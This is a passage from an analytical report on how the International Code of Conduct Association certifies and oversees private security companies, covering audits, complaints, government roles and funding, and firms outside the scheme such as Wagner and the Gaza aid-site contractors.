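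Most of the recent growth in membership came from client demand. The Association's staff told its board that tenders increasingly require certification in markets such as Iraq and Somalia, and that a few companies join because they agree with the Association's aims. Every security company working on the pipeline that TotalEnergies is helping to build from Uganda's oilfields has to be a member. More member companies now work in Iraq than in any other country, and most of Iraq's larger security companies have joined. This is a considerable change in the country where the trouble began, but clients there are relying on the certificate, which makes the next question more pressing.

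### What a certificate proves

SGA's certificate attests that its "systems and policies" fully meet the Code's principles. The Code defines certification in the same terms. The Association has sometimes promised clients more. An earlier version of ICoCA's *Certification* page, for example, offered assurance that a company's "procedures and practices" comply with the Code. An audit of management systems provides good evidence about procedures but much weaker evidence about practices, because the auditors are on site only briefly and everyone knows they are there.

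In *Certifying Private Security Companies* (2019), a peer-reviewed study, MacLeod and Rebecca DeWinter-Schmitt examined whether audits of this kind are an adequate and effective way to make security companies internalise their responsibility to respect human rights. A company that internalises this responsibility considers human rights in ordinary decisions, such as whom to hire or which contract to refuse, and not only in the documents it shows auditors. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt used participant observation, interviews and public data, and concluded that certification could not be relied on to achieve this without specific further measures.

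Their methods are well suited to finding out how companies and auditors treat the human rights requirements in a standard. They cannot show whether guards at certified companies hurt fewer people than guards at uncertified ones, because that would take reliable incident records from both, and uncertified companies have little reason to supply them.

The audit rules give some grounds for these doubts. The company being audited is the auditor's customer. UKAS also tells auditors to consider safety when they choose which sites to visit, including any danger the audit would create for the company's operations. This is sensible, but it may exclude the places where guards are most likely to shoot someone. In 2019, seven years after PSC.1 came out, UKAS said that human rights was a new subject for auditors and warned that any training had to be robust and long enough to cover the whole range of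 topics.

The Association replies that its oversight goes beyond the audit. In the current version of its *Certification* page, ICoCA describes certification as part of "an ongoing accountability framework" that includes monitoring, reporting, complaints and the involvement of civil society. This is a fair reply to critics who look only at the outside audit, because ISO 18788 by itself comes with no yearly report to campaigners and governments and no board on which they sit. But the strength of the reply depends on how much monitoring happens.

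Much of the monitoring happens at a distance. Companies write their own yearly assessments, which the public cannot read. The Association's companies work in 107 territories, and its small staff cannot be in most of them. In its annual report, the Association concedes that monitoring cannot be "a remote, top-down exercise" and needs close contact with local people. It still hopes to have permanent regional staff and is seeking money for them. Subcontracting is another weak point. The Code requires certified companies to vet the smaller firms they hire and hold them to the same rules, but in April 2026 the Association's staff listed better oversight of these arrangements as a priority.

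Suppose Blackwater had applied for a certificate in early 2007. It had a written rule against offensive fire and a system of incident reports, so a hurried auditor might have passed it on both counts. A careful auditor would have read the reports, as congressional staff did later that year, and seen how often the guards had fired first. That would have been strong grounds for refusing the certificate. An audit can therefore catch a pattern of misconduct, provided the company records its shootings honestly and the auditor reads the records skeptically.

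It would have been much less likely to stop a single team from disobeying orders on one afternoon, or to uncover a shooting that the guards had agreed to hide, as they tried to do in Al-Hillah. In practice, auditors and the Association's staff have to learn about such cases from a guard willing to report colleagues or a victim who knows where to complain.

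## Complaints against security companies

The Association gives victims a formal way to complain, which Anthropic's usage policy does not give to people whom its customers harm. In its Articles, however, the Association describes the process as support for member companies, which have to handle grievances themselves. Staff mostly check whether the company has a fair procedure for hearing the victim, and then direct the victim to it. Whether a guard was right to shoot is a matter for the Association's monitoring work or for a court.

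### How the process works

The first step is the company's own complaints procedure. ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct* (2021) requires companies to accept complaints from staff and outsiders, investigate them promptly and impartially, offer an effective remedy, and protect people who complain in good faith from retaliation. ICoCA's *Interpretative Guidance* (2020), a manual on setting up these procedures, also covers confidential complaints and how to tell people the procedure exists.

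The Association is inconsistent about who may complain to it. ICoCA's web page *Registering a Complaint* invites complaints from anyone who has suffered harm or has reason to believe that a company has broken the Code or is about to. Under the Articles, a complaint must describe specific conduct that would break the Code if the account is true, and it must allege harm to the person complaining or to someone that person represents. A guard who saw a colleague shoot a bystander would qualify under the web page but could fail to qualify under the Articles, though his information might still be useful to the Association's monitoring staff.

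ICoCA's *Procédures relatives à la réception et au traitement des plaintes* (2020), the French edition of its complaints procedure, requires complainants to identify the company, describe what happened, say when and where, and state in writing that the account is true. People who fear reprisals can describe themselves as, for example, a "local landowner" or "former employee" instead of giving their names, as long as an authorised representative provides contact details and a separate confidential note explains the fear. If something is missing, staff return the complaint with an explanation, and the complainant can correct and resubmit it.

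Staff promise to do nothing without the consent of the person concerned. If they cannot pursue a case without revealing who complained, they must explain what they would disclose, and the complainant can withdraw. Both sides must also promise in writing to keep everything about the case confidential. This protects a frightened witness, but it also stops a victim from telling neighbours or journalists what the company offered. According to ICoCA's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024), an agreement that the Swiss government approved in July 2019 protects the confidentiality of the Association's documents. A victim who later sues may therefore struggle to get the file.

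If a complaint alleges a crime, the Association's staff pause their work on it, find out which police force or court could handle the crime, and tell the complainant. The Association may also report the facts itself after consulting the complainant. The board decides whether to refer the case and whether the Association should continue with any part of it. Passing the most serious allegations to prosecutors makes sense in a country with working courts, but it would have achieved little in Iraq in 2005, when foreign contractors had immunity there.

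In other cases, staff check whether the company or a court has already dealt with the matter and whether the company's own procedure is good enough. If the procedure is adequate, they have 30 days to tell the complainant about it and about any alternatives, such as a grievance office run by the company's client, arbitration or a lawsuit. If it is not, the board can recommend changes. The complainant then gets a choice, normally within 60 days, between a settlement negotiated with staff help and mediation by an outsider whom both sides accept. Staff must stay neutral and cannot advise either side, so a villager without a lawyer may be negotiating against a company with several lawyers.

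The board may close a case as soon as the complainant has chosen a procedure, before anyone knows the outcome. Staff also close a case if the complainant turns down every option. A case counted as "closed" in the Association's statistics could therefore have ended with a family receiving compensation or giving up.

### What the Association cannot do

The Articles state that the Association "shall not impose a specific award on the parties", so it cannot order a company to pay compensation or apologise. It also cannot compel evidence. Companies must cooperate in good faith, but only as far as the law and their contracts allow. A confidentiality clause in a client's contract, for example, could stop a company from sharing an incident report. The company would then have to explain the obstacle and look for another way to help.

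As in its monitoring work, the board can suspend a company that does not make the recommended corrections in reasonable time. It can also terminate the company's membership, and it can use either sanction if the company does not cooperate in good faith. The deadline for unpaid dues is more exact. The board can suspend or expel a company that has not paid within 60 days of a notice.

If a member company's guards killed a bystander today, as Blackwater's did in Al-Hillah, and the family complained, the Association could report the killing to prosecutors, examine the company's complaints procedure and suggest a mediator. If the company offered $5,000, the amount the State Department asked Blackwater to pay, the Association could not raise the offer. The board could conclude that the procedure offers no effective remedy and press for changes under threat of suspension. Staff could also pass the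 case to the Association's monitoring staff. Through monitoring, the board can find a breach of the Code and may publish a statement about the outcome.

### Complaints since 2015

ICoCA counted 48 complaints between 2015 and the end of 2024, five of them in 2024. It reported nine more in 2025 and turned away another nine because they concerned organisations that were not security companies. Its staff were also pursuing seven compliance concerns with companies that year. ICoCA terminated no memberships.

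Complaints have risen faster than membership. ICoCA (2023) reported two complaints in the year to October 2023, when 127 companies belonged.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Companies at the end of October | 127 | 157 | 177 |
| Complaints per 100 companies | 1.6 | 3.2 | 5.1 |

Nine complaints a year is still a tiny number for 177 companies.

The complaints page also lists ten "Code violations" since 2015, which are almost certainly allegations rather than findings against companies. The page lists 38 "non-Code violations" as well, and the two figures add up to 48, the total number of complaints. In an earlier table covering 2023, ICoCA counted five complaints "alleging violation of the Code". If all five complaints from 2024 also alleged violations, that makes ten. The complaints process is not designed to establish whether a guard or company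 broke the Code, so it would not normally produce such findings.

The page labels both figures "members only", which cannot be right either, because only 14 of the 45 complaints made by the end of 2023 were against members. The totals do not quite match, since 45 complaints plus the five from 2024 would make 50. Two sets of figures for 2023 also give different all-time counts of compliance concerns, 16 and 26. The errors are small, but there are so few cases that a handful of misfiled complaints could change the overall pattern.

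Some complaints have been about unpaid wages and broken employment contracts. Of the 16 compliance concerns the Association had recorded by October 2023, ten were about management and governance and three were about misconduct by staff. Few if any complaints appear to have involved shootings like those that led to the Code.

The companies' own reports contain even less. In the year to October 2023, no member company reported any complaint or incident. For 2024 the website lists five incidents, two of which involved the use of force. Yet the Code requires companies to write up every shooting, and Blackwater alone recorded 195 shootings in under three years. Most guards today work in far calmer places than Baghdad in 2006, and companies may tell the Association only about incidents that might have broken the Code. Even so, the reports probably omit many incidents.

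### Companies that left

The Association reported no terminations in 2023 or 2025. Its 2023 report gave failing to submit the yearly self-assessment and cooperating in bad faith as the two possible grounds for termination. It did not list breaking the Code as a separate ground.

Companies can also leave without a sanction. The Association had 157 companies at the end of October 2024, and 34 more joined over the next year. It then reported 177 companies rather than 191, so about 14 must have left. The same calculation for the previous year shows no departures.

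The annual report does not explain why these companies left. Some may have closed, merged or stopped paying, and nothing suggests that any of them faced a complaint. But a company that resigned during an investigation would appear the same in the report as one that went out of business. Clients checking a bidder's history would learn more if the Association published the names of the companies that left and their reasons.

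### The North Mara mine

In April 2024 UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council, sent a letter alleging human rights violations at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in northern Tanzania. The letter mentioned the mine's private security company, which held the Association's certificate. In board minutes, ICoCA (2026) identifies the company as SGA Tanzania, a subsidiary of SGA Security Group.

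The Association's staff visited in December 2024, nearly eight months after the letter. It was their first field-based review of this kind, although the Articles had allowed them since 2013. ICoCA's *Monitoring* describes spot checks "in response to complaints or known challenges" as part of the Association's normal work. Staff had visited members' sites before, but sometimes for other purposes. In October 2023 they spent three days at Geita, another Tanzanian gold mine, documenting a security model that included SGA and that they considered innovative.

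Staff interviewed local civil society groups before going to North Mara. During the preparations and the visit, they also spoke to private guards, mine managers, police and community representatives. They found no evidence that SGA was breaking the Code, and no credible evidence that it was involved in human rights abuses. They also concluded that the contract did not conflict with the Code.

The Association examined the private guards and how they fitted into Barrick's wider security arrangements, but did not investigate the police. RAID, a British human rights group, and MiningWatch Canada have for years documented deaths and injuries among local people at North Mara, and attribute many of them to Tanzanian police who help protect the mine. The Association's findings and these reports could both be true, since SGA's guards may behave well while police at the same site shoot people.

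The conduct of guards is harder to separate from the conduct of police when they work together. A private guard might spot an intruder and call the police, who then shoot the intruder. The guard hasn't fired a weapon, but the company ought to know what usually follows such a call and whether it should change its instructions. Finding out would require evidence about police conduct, which the Association did not set out to collect.

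The public also cannot check the review. The Association gave SGA and Barrick a detailed report and recommendations. The short account in the Association's annual report omits how long the visit lasted, how many people staff interviewed and what they recommended. According to that account, Barrick's community projects and its use of a professional security company appear to have improved relations with local people. The board's minutes record that a summary report was available, but not to whom.

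Barrick is one of the Association's Observers, a non-voting status open to clients of security companies, among others. In April 2026 staff told the board that Observers face no formal requirement about past conduct and have no terms of reference (ICoCA). So the Association was reviewing a paying member at a site belonging to one of its own Observers. The board heard a summary on 6 October 2025, five days after ICoCA had renewed SGA's certificate. Directors may have learned the result earlier, and the findings gave no reason to refuse renewal, but outsiders cannot verify any of this.

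The review is reasonable evidence that SGA's guards were not committing serious, widespread abuses that local groups knew about, but weak evidence about the mine as a whole. It also shows that the Association can act without a formal complaint, since the UN letter led to the visit.

### Why so few people complain

Good conduct probably explains some of the low numbers, since companies that volunteer for supervision are likely to be better than average. But the companies reported no complaints at all for 2022–23, which is hard to believe. In October 2023 the Association published a two-year study, *When the Abused becomes the Abuser*, which included surveys of 1,000 guards each in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. It found poor working conditions in many countries and linked them to the risk that badly treated guards would abuse others. Some of the guards presumably worked for companies outside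 the Association. Still, if conditions were that poor across the industry, at least a few guards at 127 companies should have complained to their employers.

There is better evidence that people don't complain because they don't know about the process. In late 2023, eight years into the period its complaint figures cover, the Association was still revising the procedure and planned to advertise it only afterwards. The number of complaints then rose from two to five to nine. Better publicity would explain the rise, but the Association has not shown that it was the cause. Half of the people who complained in 2025 did so about a kind of organisation the Association does not cover, so even those who find the Association often misunderstand its role. A villager also needs to know which company employs the guard and that the company belongs to the Association. At North Mara the employer is SGA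 Tanzania, but the certificate is in the name of SGA Security.

Lack of internet access is another barrier. In October 2025 the board backed a change to the Code that would let companies publicise their grievance procedures by means other than a website, partly because few people are online in many countries. Members were to vote on it that December. The Association's own complaint form is also on a website.

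The Association could easily lower the language barrier to complaints. Its staff take complaints in English, French, Spanish, Italian and German, and may ask a civil society member to help with other languages. Many member companies work in Iraq and East Africa, so Arabic, Somali and Swahili, in which the Association has offered online courses for guards, would be more useful than Italian or German. The effect of language could be estimated by comparing complaints from, for example, French-speaking Congo and Somalia, but the Association publishes no figures by country.

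Fear is hard to measure because people who are too frightened to complain usually leave no record. The rules on anonymity help, but the process may send a complainant back to the company whose armed guards caused the harm. If fear were a major factor, many complainants would probably withdraw when staff ask permission to reveal their identities. The Association could publish the number of withdrawals without endangering anyone.

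The last explanation is that people who know about the process do not expect a remedy from it. The Association's civil society members are the best test of this. They include about 60 organisations in 25 countries, and more than 40 of them help monitor companies. They know the rules, often speak the local language and can file complaints for victims. In 2022–23 the Association trained some of them in Geneva and discussed the complaints process at length. If victims lacked only information or a translator, these groups should have filed complaints regularly. In the nine years to the end of 2023, there were 14 complaints against member companies from all sources.

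The groups have put effort into the courts instead. In August 2025 the Association, the Swiss-based organisation TRIAL International and partners in six countries launched the Corporate Accountability Initiative. Its budget is €3.5 million over four years, partly funded by the European Union. It trains local groups to document abuses involving private security and helps them bring lawsuits. The Association says the project is needed because very few such cases have led to successful prosecutions, which leaves most victims without a remedy. Groups seeking compensation for victims have good reason to prefer courts, even slow ones, to a process that cannot award any.

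Most ordinary victims who do not complain probably do not know that they can, and the groups that could help them stay silent because they expect little to come of a complaint. The new training may show which reason matters more. The first regional course took place in Lubumbashi, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in July 2025, and courses in Nigeria and Mozambique were due to follow. If complaints from these countries increase, lack of knowledge was a large part of the problem. If the groups collect evidence of abuse by member companies but take it elsewhere, the complaints process itself is weak.

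Outsiders could follow complaints if the Association published the register that its rules provide for. The register is meant to list each complaint's date, the company, the type of alleged violation and the outcome, unless the board decides otherwise. The complaints page and the annual reports for 2023 and 2025 give only totals. The 2025 figures are less detailed than those for 2023, and the 2024 report has no section on complaints. The Association has made more public reporting on complaints a priority for 2025–26.

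Publishing the register would also put some pressure on companies, since clients could see which ones had ignored a recommendation. The Association's formal threat is loss of membership, which hurts only companies whose customers require membership.

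## Governments as members, funders and customers

The Association cannot make customers insist on membership. It depends on laws, tenders and contract clauses that other people write.

Before the Association opened, openDemocracy wrote that certification could become a market norm if the United States and Britain made participation a condition of winning government contracts. The Swiss government had said it would impose such a condition, and the British government had given similar signals. The three governments have since taken different approaches.

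### Swiss law

Switzerland requires companies that provide private security services abroad from its territory to sign the Code, under Article 7 of the *Federal Act of 27 September 2013 on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (published in English by droit-bilingue.ch). Companies must also declare their plans in advance. Under Article 10, a declaration must describe the work, the client and the staff, including their training, and contain proof that the company has joined the Code. The foreign ministry (FDFA) assigned enforcement to the section that also handles export controls, according to its *Federal Act on Private Security Services Provided Abroad (PSSA)*.

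The Council of Europe's *Federal Law on Private Security Provision Abroad (LPSP) and its Ordinance (OPSP)* describes the rules as requiring companies to join the Association, as does an ICoCA case study. A duty only to sign the Code would achieve little, because signing does not by itself bring any supervision.

The act refers to the Code as it stood on 9 November 2010. If the Association amends the Code, as it did in 2021, the amendment applies under the act only if the responsible Swiss department accepts it, and the department may not accept an amendment that contradicts the act. This stops security companies and foreign governments, which vote in the Association, from changing Swiss law by changing the Code, but it also means that the law can fall behind the Code.

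The Swiss act reaches few companies, since only 21 filed declarations in 2025. ICoCA's case study says the declarations and reviews ensure that Swiss companies comply with the Code. That claim is too strong, because proof of accession shows only that a company has joined, and the ministry now rarely opens a review.

Switzerland may have had more influence as a customer. Some Swiss embassies require the Association's certificate in their contracts, so they can impose this condition on local guarding firms that Swiss law does not cover. In April 2026 staff told the board that tenders alone do not explain why companies now join from so many countries, and gave the embassies as an example of how diplomacy helps. ICoCA's minutes do not include the number of companies involved.

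### American defence contracts

In a 2008 defence act, Congress ordered the US Defense Department to put a clause on the selection, training, equipment and conduct of guards into its security contracts. In a 2011 act, it told the department to require third-party certification. Krahmann (2016) recounts in *Choice, voice, and exit* that the department then commissioned ASIS, a security industry association, to help write the standard that became PSC.1.

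The clause now in use, *Defense Contractors Performing Private Security Functions Outside the United States* (2023), covers guarding and any other work that requires staff to carry weapons. It applies only in areas of combat, peace operations and certain other military activity abroad. Contractors must report every shot their guards fire and every person they kill or injure. They must also report non-lethal measures, such as scaring off a driver without shooting. They have to give investigators access to employees, comply with PSC.1 or ISO 18788, and pass these terms on to subcontractors.

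The Defense Department can impose sanctions that the Association cannot. A contracting officer can order a company to replace a guard at the company's expense. Breaches go into the databases that officials consult before awarding later contracts, and a company working for performance-based fees can lose them or have to repay them. Companies also cannot excuse a breach by blaming the government's failure to supervise them, a defence they might otherwise have tried in Iraq.

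But the clause mentions neither the Code nor the Association. A company can meet all of its terms without joining the Association, and so without accepting its monitoring or complaints process. The clause brings in the Code only indirectly, through a standard that Krahmann found only recommends following the Code. The clause also requires companies to "comply with" a standard, which is weaker than requiring a certificate. A companion standard, PSC.2, allows a company to assess itself or be assessed by its customer, although Congress had asked for a third party.

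Timing further limited the effect of PSC.1, which became a condition of defence work just as most of that work was disappearing. In 2012, the year the standard came out, the department had up to 28,686 private security staff in Afghanistan. By 2014 it had 5,591, mainly because President Karzai had moved most armed guarding to a state force.

### The rewrite of US acquisition rules

In April 2025 the president ordered officials to cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide purchasing rulebook, down to provisions required by statute or needed for sound procurement. The Defense Department also rewrote its own supplement. The private security clause remained in both.

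DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 25* (2026), a department-wide departure from the published regulation, has been in effect since 17 February 2026. It moves the requirement to use the clause from section 225.302-6 to section 225.702-6 and keeps the clause's January 2023 date and two standards. The published version, DFARS's *225.302-6 Contract clause* (2026), still had the old number in May 2026, but the requirement is the same.

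The government-wide clause is also intact. Courtney, the chief procurement officer of the Department of Homeland Security, listed it in *FAR Class Deviation (Number 26-09) for FAR Part 25* among the clauses that the overhaul kept without changes. That department's version took effect in November 2025. The government-wide clause is less demanding than the defence one. In 2016 the government moved the requirements specific to the Defense Department into the defence rules (Federal Register, 2016). The Defense Department had consolidated its own requirements earlier that year, when it also accepted ISO 18788 as an alternative to PSC.1, according to another Federal Register (2016) notice.

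None of the new text is final. The deviations come first, followed by formal rulemaking with public comment, as the law firm Wiley explains in *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026). Formal rulemaking for the government-wide rules began on 23 June 2026 with four proposed rules, on which the public had a month to comment (Redstone GCI, *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments*, 2026).

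The clause probably survived the order to delete whatever the law did not require because Congress had mandated one by statute. An ordinary contract term, or a rule officials had adopted on their own initiative, would not have had that protection.

### The State Department and Britain

The defence clause does not bind the State Department, which hired Blackwater. The department's requirements for its guards come from the government-wide clause and from terms in its own contracts, which it can change with each new contract.

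Unlike Switzerland, Britain did not write the Code into law. Krahmann reported in 2016 that the Foreign Office, like the Pentagon, required PSC.1 from companies that wanted to work for it. She quotes the American rule but no British one, so the evidence for the British requirement is weaker. Britain's clearest contribution has been funding the Association.

### Demand from clients

In April 2026 the Association's staff estimated that clients drive about 90% of market demand. This is a rough guess, since staff gave no method and were using the figure to argue for spending more effort on clients. But their other reports to the board also support the view that clients drive demand. In markets such as Iraq, where tenders increasingly require the certificate, many companies now apply for it directly instead of starting in a lower tier.

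Some of these clients are companies. The membership rule on the East Africa Crude Oil Pipeline, which covers firms such as Saracen Uganda, gives the Association access as well as members. TotalEnergies has invited the Association's staff to visit the project, which the staff said would not have happened several years ago. They went in March 2026 with a film crew to document how the rule was raising standards, and the board discussed suggesting that TotalEnergies include the case study in its sustainability report. A visit to film a success story with the client is a poor way to find out whether guards mistreat anyone.

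Companies that hire guards can become Observers of the Association if they have shown support for the Code, but nothing defines what counts as support. Staff suggested requiring clearer evidence, such as a reference to the Association in the applicant's procurement documents. Clients with Observer status would then have promised to use their buying power to support the Code. The proposal is still under discussion.

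### Ten member governments

Governments can also join the Association. Three had joined by 2017. By late 2025 there were eight: Australia, Canada, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay (ICoCA). Belize joined in the last quarter of 2025 and Panama in the first quarter of 2026, bringing the total to ten.

About a sixth of the states that support the Montreux Document have joined the Association, including only six of the 17 that drafted it. Most member governments hire guards abroad or are home to companies that supply them, and none is in Africa, Asia or the Middle East. Iraq has not joined, despite its many member companies. Neither has Uganda, which the Association's staff call the largest exporter of security personnel.

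The recent members joined as a result of a recruitment push in Latin America, which began about two years earlier with technical support in Uruguay, continued with a conference organised with the Organization of American States, and relied heavily on local civil society groups. Talks with Guatemala and Honduras are under way. Even so, the minutes describe the results of years of recruiting governments as "limited". One suggestion was to use the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine each other's human rights records, to recommend that governments join.

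Governments' reluctance to join is easy to understand. A government can require the certificate in its tenders without being a member, and a country where the guards work could get most of the benefits of joining through its own licensing law. Membership offers a vote and a chance at a board seat.

### The Association's accounts

Governments are also the main source of the Association's money, as its audited accounts show.

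| Swiss francs | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 552,912 | 455,235 |
| Switzerland | 380,909 | 378,000 |
| United States | 200,762 | 108,167 |
| Membership dues and fees | 688,661 | 682,345 |
| Other income | 867 | 134,005 |
| **Total income** | **1,824,111** | **1,757,752** |
| Spending | 2,143,693 | 2,023,292 |
| Reserve at the end of the year | 501,853 | 236,313 |

Governments supplied about 54% of the Association's income in 2024, down from 62% the year before, and companies' dues and joining fees supplied 39%. The US State Department's contribution fell by almost half, and the British contribution fell by about the same amount in francs. For 2025 the Association named the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as its government funders, but not the United States, although an American official still sat on its board.

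Income from dues and fees did not make up the difference. It fell slightly, even though more companies were members, because large companies paid less and Observers stopped paying a fee. The Association ended 2024 with a deficit of CHF 265,540 and covered it from its reserve, as it had done with a similar deficit in 2023. The remaining reserve would cover about six weeks of spending, which is not enough for another deficit of that size. The Association's 2025 budget was 6% below its 2024 spending.

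The Association had no more than ten full-time employees on average in 2024, and salaries and other staff costs took 60% of spending. All staff travel that year cost CHF 77,447, less than half as much as rent and offices, although member companies were working in around a hundred territories. Fourteen staff, including two interns, attended the April 2026 board meeting, and only one had a job title that mentioned compliance. The small staff and travel budget explain much of the delay in starting field reviews.

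### Customers as overseers

Elke Krahmann, a professor of security studies, asked whether governments could be relied on, as customers, to enforce standards they had not put into law. She borrowed the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that dissatisfied customers can choose a better supplier, complain to the one they have, or leave, and looked at how the US government had used these options.

The American government chose its security companies badly. Between 2003 and 2008, 310 companies had contracts or subcontracts to provide security in Iraq for American agencies or the firms working for them, but ten of them received 75% of the money. The government favoured large, open-ended contracts that few companies could handle. Blackwater, under later names, went on winning defence work in Afghanistan after the Nisour Square killings of 2007. The government did more to press the companies it hired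 to improve, mainly by writing standards into contracts, but it enforced those standards weakly. Almost 40% of the officials who monitored certain guarding contracts in Iraq told a government inspector that their training had not prepared them for the job, and a quarter said they lacked the time to do it.

Krahmann concluded in *Private Security Industry Self-Regulation* that governments cannot rely on customers to enforce standards, because buyers weigh standards against price and convenience, and mergers leave them fewer companies to switch to. Self-regulation therefore needs a credible threat that governments will regulate if it fails. Officials at the Association shared part of this view. One of them, Chris Sanderson, told the European Parliament in 2015 that clients' behaviour was critical to the scheme's success.

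The Association's later growth does not show whether customers would punish bad conduct, which was her question, though it is the best evidence against her argument. Since 2016 clients have brought in companies from dozens of countries. Many of those clients, including oil companies and embassies, were outside her study, which covered a single government. The growth shows that customers will ask for a certificate, which is easy for them. Dropping a supplier in the middle of a dangerous contract is much harder, and the State Department would not do it with Blackwater.

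The same conflict exists inside the Association. In 2024–25 the American and British directors sat on the board committee that deals with certification, monitoring and complaints. If a complaint concerned a company that guarded a British embassy, a British official would help oversee his own government's supplier. The two company directors and two civil society directors on the committee limit the effect of this conflict, and a government customer knows more about its guards than most outsiders do.

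Funding gives governments a less visible form of influence. Annual dues averaged roughly CHF 4,100 per company in 2024, so the Association could expel almost any single member with little financial effect. Losing the British grant would have cost it as much as losing about 110 average companies. It is therefore fairly independent of any one company but not of its main donors. The British money was also tied to particular projects, while the Swiss and American grants were mostly for general use. Funders' priorities shape the work. Staff told the board that Ukraine had become a priority for guidance on hiring veterans partly because Switzerland had funds available. There is nothing sinister in that, but a donor seems very unlikely to offer funds for an inquiry into its own embassy guards.

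Some critics object to the whole arrangement. *The regulation of private military and security companies*, a study of power in these schemes, argues that they strengthen those who regard security companies as normal and legitimate. It also finds that Western governments used the schemes to get around the UN process, which was less friendly to privatisation. The record supports this criticism. The United States and Britain opposed a global licensing regime and backed voluntary standards instead, and as the largest customers they had an obvious interest in doing so. *A Step Too Far*, an article in the RUSI Journal, holds that only public oversight can make states meet their obligations under international law. It is right that the Association cannot hold a government to account, but the UN talks have not produced a public overseer that could replace it.

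A neutral body without customers behind it would have had little leverage over companies, so some conflict of interest was probably unavoidable. Public law can reduce the need for such conflicts, because a legal requirement does not lapse when a buyer finds it inconvenient. Even the prospect of a law seems to work. The staff reported that in Uganda the expectation that certification may become mandatory is influencing companies' decisions to move up to a higher tier, as Krahmann said a credible threat of regulation would.

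## Companies that stayed outside the system

Most security companies that join the Association do so because a customer asks them to. Companies whose customers do not ask can stay outside, and some of the most serious recent allegations concern these companies.

### The Wagner Group

The Wagner Group was a Russian military company that fought for Russia in Ukraine and worked for several African governments. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, put its strength at up to 50,000 after it recruited Russian convicts and foreigners for that war. Wagner protected the leaders of the Central African Republic for years. It gained gold, diamond and timber concessions there in exchange for security, military training, weapons and propaganda, according to ICoCA's *Modern Mercenaries*. Hundreds more Wagner fighters arrived in 2023, before a referendum that abolished the limit on presidential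 terms.

The US Treasury has accused Wagner fighters of mass executions, rape and the abduction of children in the Central African Republic and Mali. The UN human rights office found strong indications that Malian troops and foreign fighters killed more than 500 people in the village of Moura in March 2022. The office did not name the foreigners' employer, but Wagner was fighting alongside Mali's army at the time.

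African governments paid for some of this work, but the Russian government was the most important client. Heinemann-Grüder, a political scientist, finds that Russia's military companies coordinate with the defence ministry, the secret services and the presidential administration. The state usually also provides their missions, resources and protection from prosecution.

Bad publicity could not drive away Wagner's government clients as it can drive away a commercial firm's. An oil company may drop a security firm after a shooting because its own reputation suffers. Russia at first denied that Wagner legally existed or had any connection with the state, and this denial was part of Wagner's value because it let Russia send fighters abroad without answering for them. A president who fears rebels may even see a reputation for brutality as a reason to hire the group.

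Procurement rules failed because they work only when a client holds a tender and makes certification a condition. Russia neither supports the Montreux Document nor belongs to the Association, and neither it nor its African partners showed any wish to have an outside body read Wagner's incident reports.

Russia's criminal code prohibits mercenary activity, so Wagner was technically illegal at home, yet it recruited openly on billboards across the country. The instrument governments are negotiating at the UN would have the same enforcement problem, because Russia would have to accept it and enforce it against its own proxy.

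Other governments turned to sanctions and bans, which did not require a company's consent. By the time a U.S. congressional hearing in 2021 or 2022 considered what more the United States and the European Union could do about Wagner, both had already imposed several rounds of financial sanctions on the group, its financier and its associates, partly over atrocities in Africa. In January 2023 the U.S. Treasury announced that it would designate Wagner a transnational criminal organisation, and in September Britain banned it as a terrorist organisation. These designations also put pressure on banks, mineral traders and governments, which risk penalties if they deal with the group.

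It is hard to say how well the sanctions worked. Wagner's biggest expansion came after several rounds of them. The Kremlin probably did more than any Western government to end the group's independence, after Wagner's fighters marched on Moscow in June 2023. The Council of Europe says the group has reportedly been reorganised as Africa Corps.

Few Wagner fighters have stood trial for war crimes, since Russia controls most of the suspects and much of the evidence. Sandnes and Karapinar examined accounts, including victims' testimony, of Wagner's conduct around Vovchansk and Martove in Ukraine's Kharkiv region in 2022 and 2023. They argue that the group's integration with the Russian army raises the question of whether Russia, as well as individual fighters, is responsible.

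Wagner may be the wrong test for a scheme meant for companies if it was in effect part of the Russian army. A paper summarised in Geneva Academy's *New Publication Examines the Effects of Private Military and Security Companies* argues that the term "private military company" hides such groups' ties to states, and proposes "proxy military companies" instead. The Association seems to have had doubts too, since it organised a panel with the Geneva Academy at one of its annual assemblies on what role, "if any", it might play with such companies.

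That role is probably very small. Russia is legally responsible for any fighters under its effective control, and no certification body could make it accept that responsibility. The American contractors in Gaza are a fairer test, because they were commercial companies from a country that belonged to the Association.

### Guards at the Gaza aid sites

Security contractors have worked alongside aid operations since the 1990s, mostly supporting aid agencies that stayed in charge, according to *New Humanitarian Actors* (2026), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. In Gaza their role became central. Israel had blocked aid from 2 March 2025. In May the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a new body backed by Israel and the United States, announced four distribution sites in the south that were to feed 1.2 million people. Two American companies, Safe Reach Solutions and UG Solutions,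 would work at the sites while Israeli soldiers secured the sites from 1,000 feet away. The United Nations and the ICRC refused to take part.

Safe Reach Solutions was responsible for overall security, and UG Solutions was its subcontractor, according to media reports collected in Shomrim's *The Man Behind Security for the Gaza Humanitarian Aid Project*. UG Solutions hired the guards.

The foundation and its main contractor, Safe Reach Solutions, were hard to tell apart. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, cites reports that the same lawyer registered both in November 2024 and that they shared a spokesperson until late May 2025. Philip Reilly, a former CIA officer who ran Safe Reach Solutions, also had close links to the foundation. The foundation said that Israel did not fund it, but its funding sources were unclear. In June the US government announced $30 million for it,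 which alarmed ICVA (2025), a network of aid organisations. The State Department had supervised Blackwater leniently, and the foundation was so close to its contractor that it had even less reason to be strict.

In July 2025 two American contractors told the Associated Press anonymously that their colleagues were using live ammunition and stun grenades as hungry Palestinians scrambled for food, and that many of the guards were unqualified and unvetted. The AP also drew on videos for its story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer published as *U.S. contractors say their colleagues are firing live ammo* (2025).

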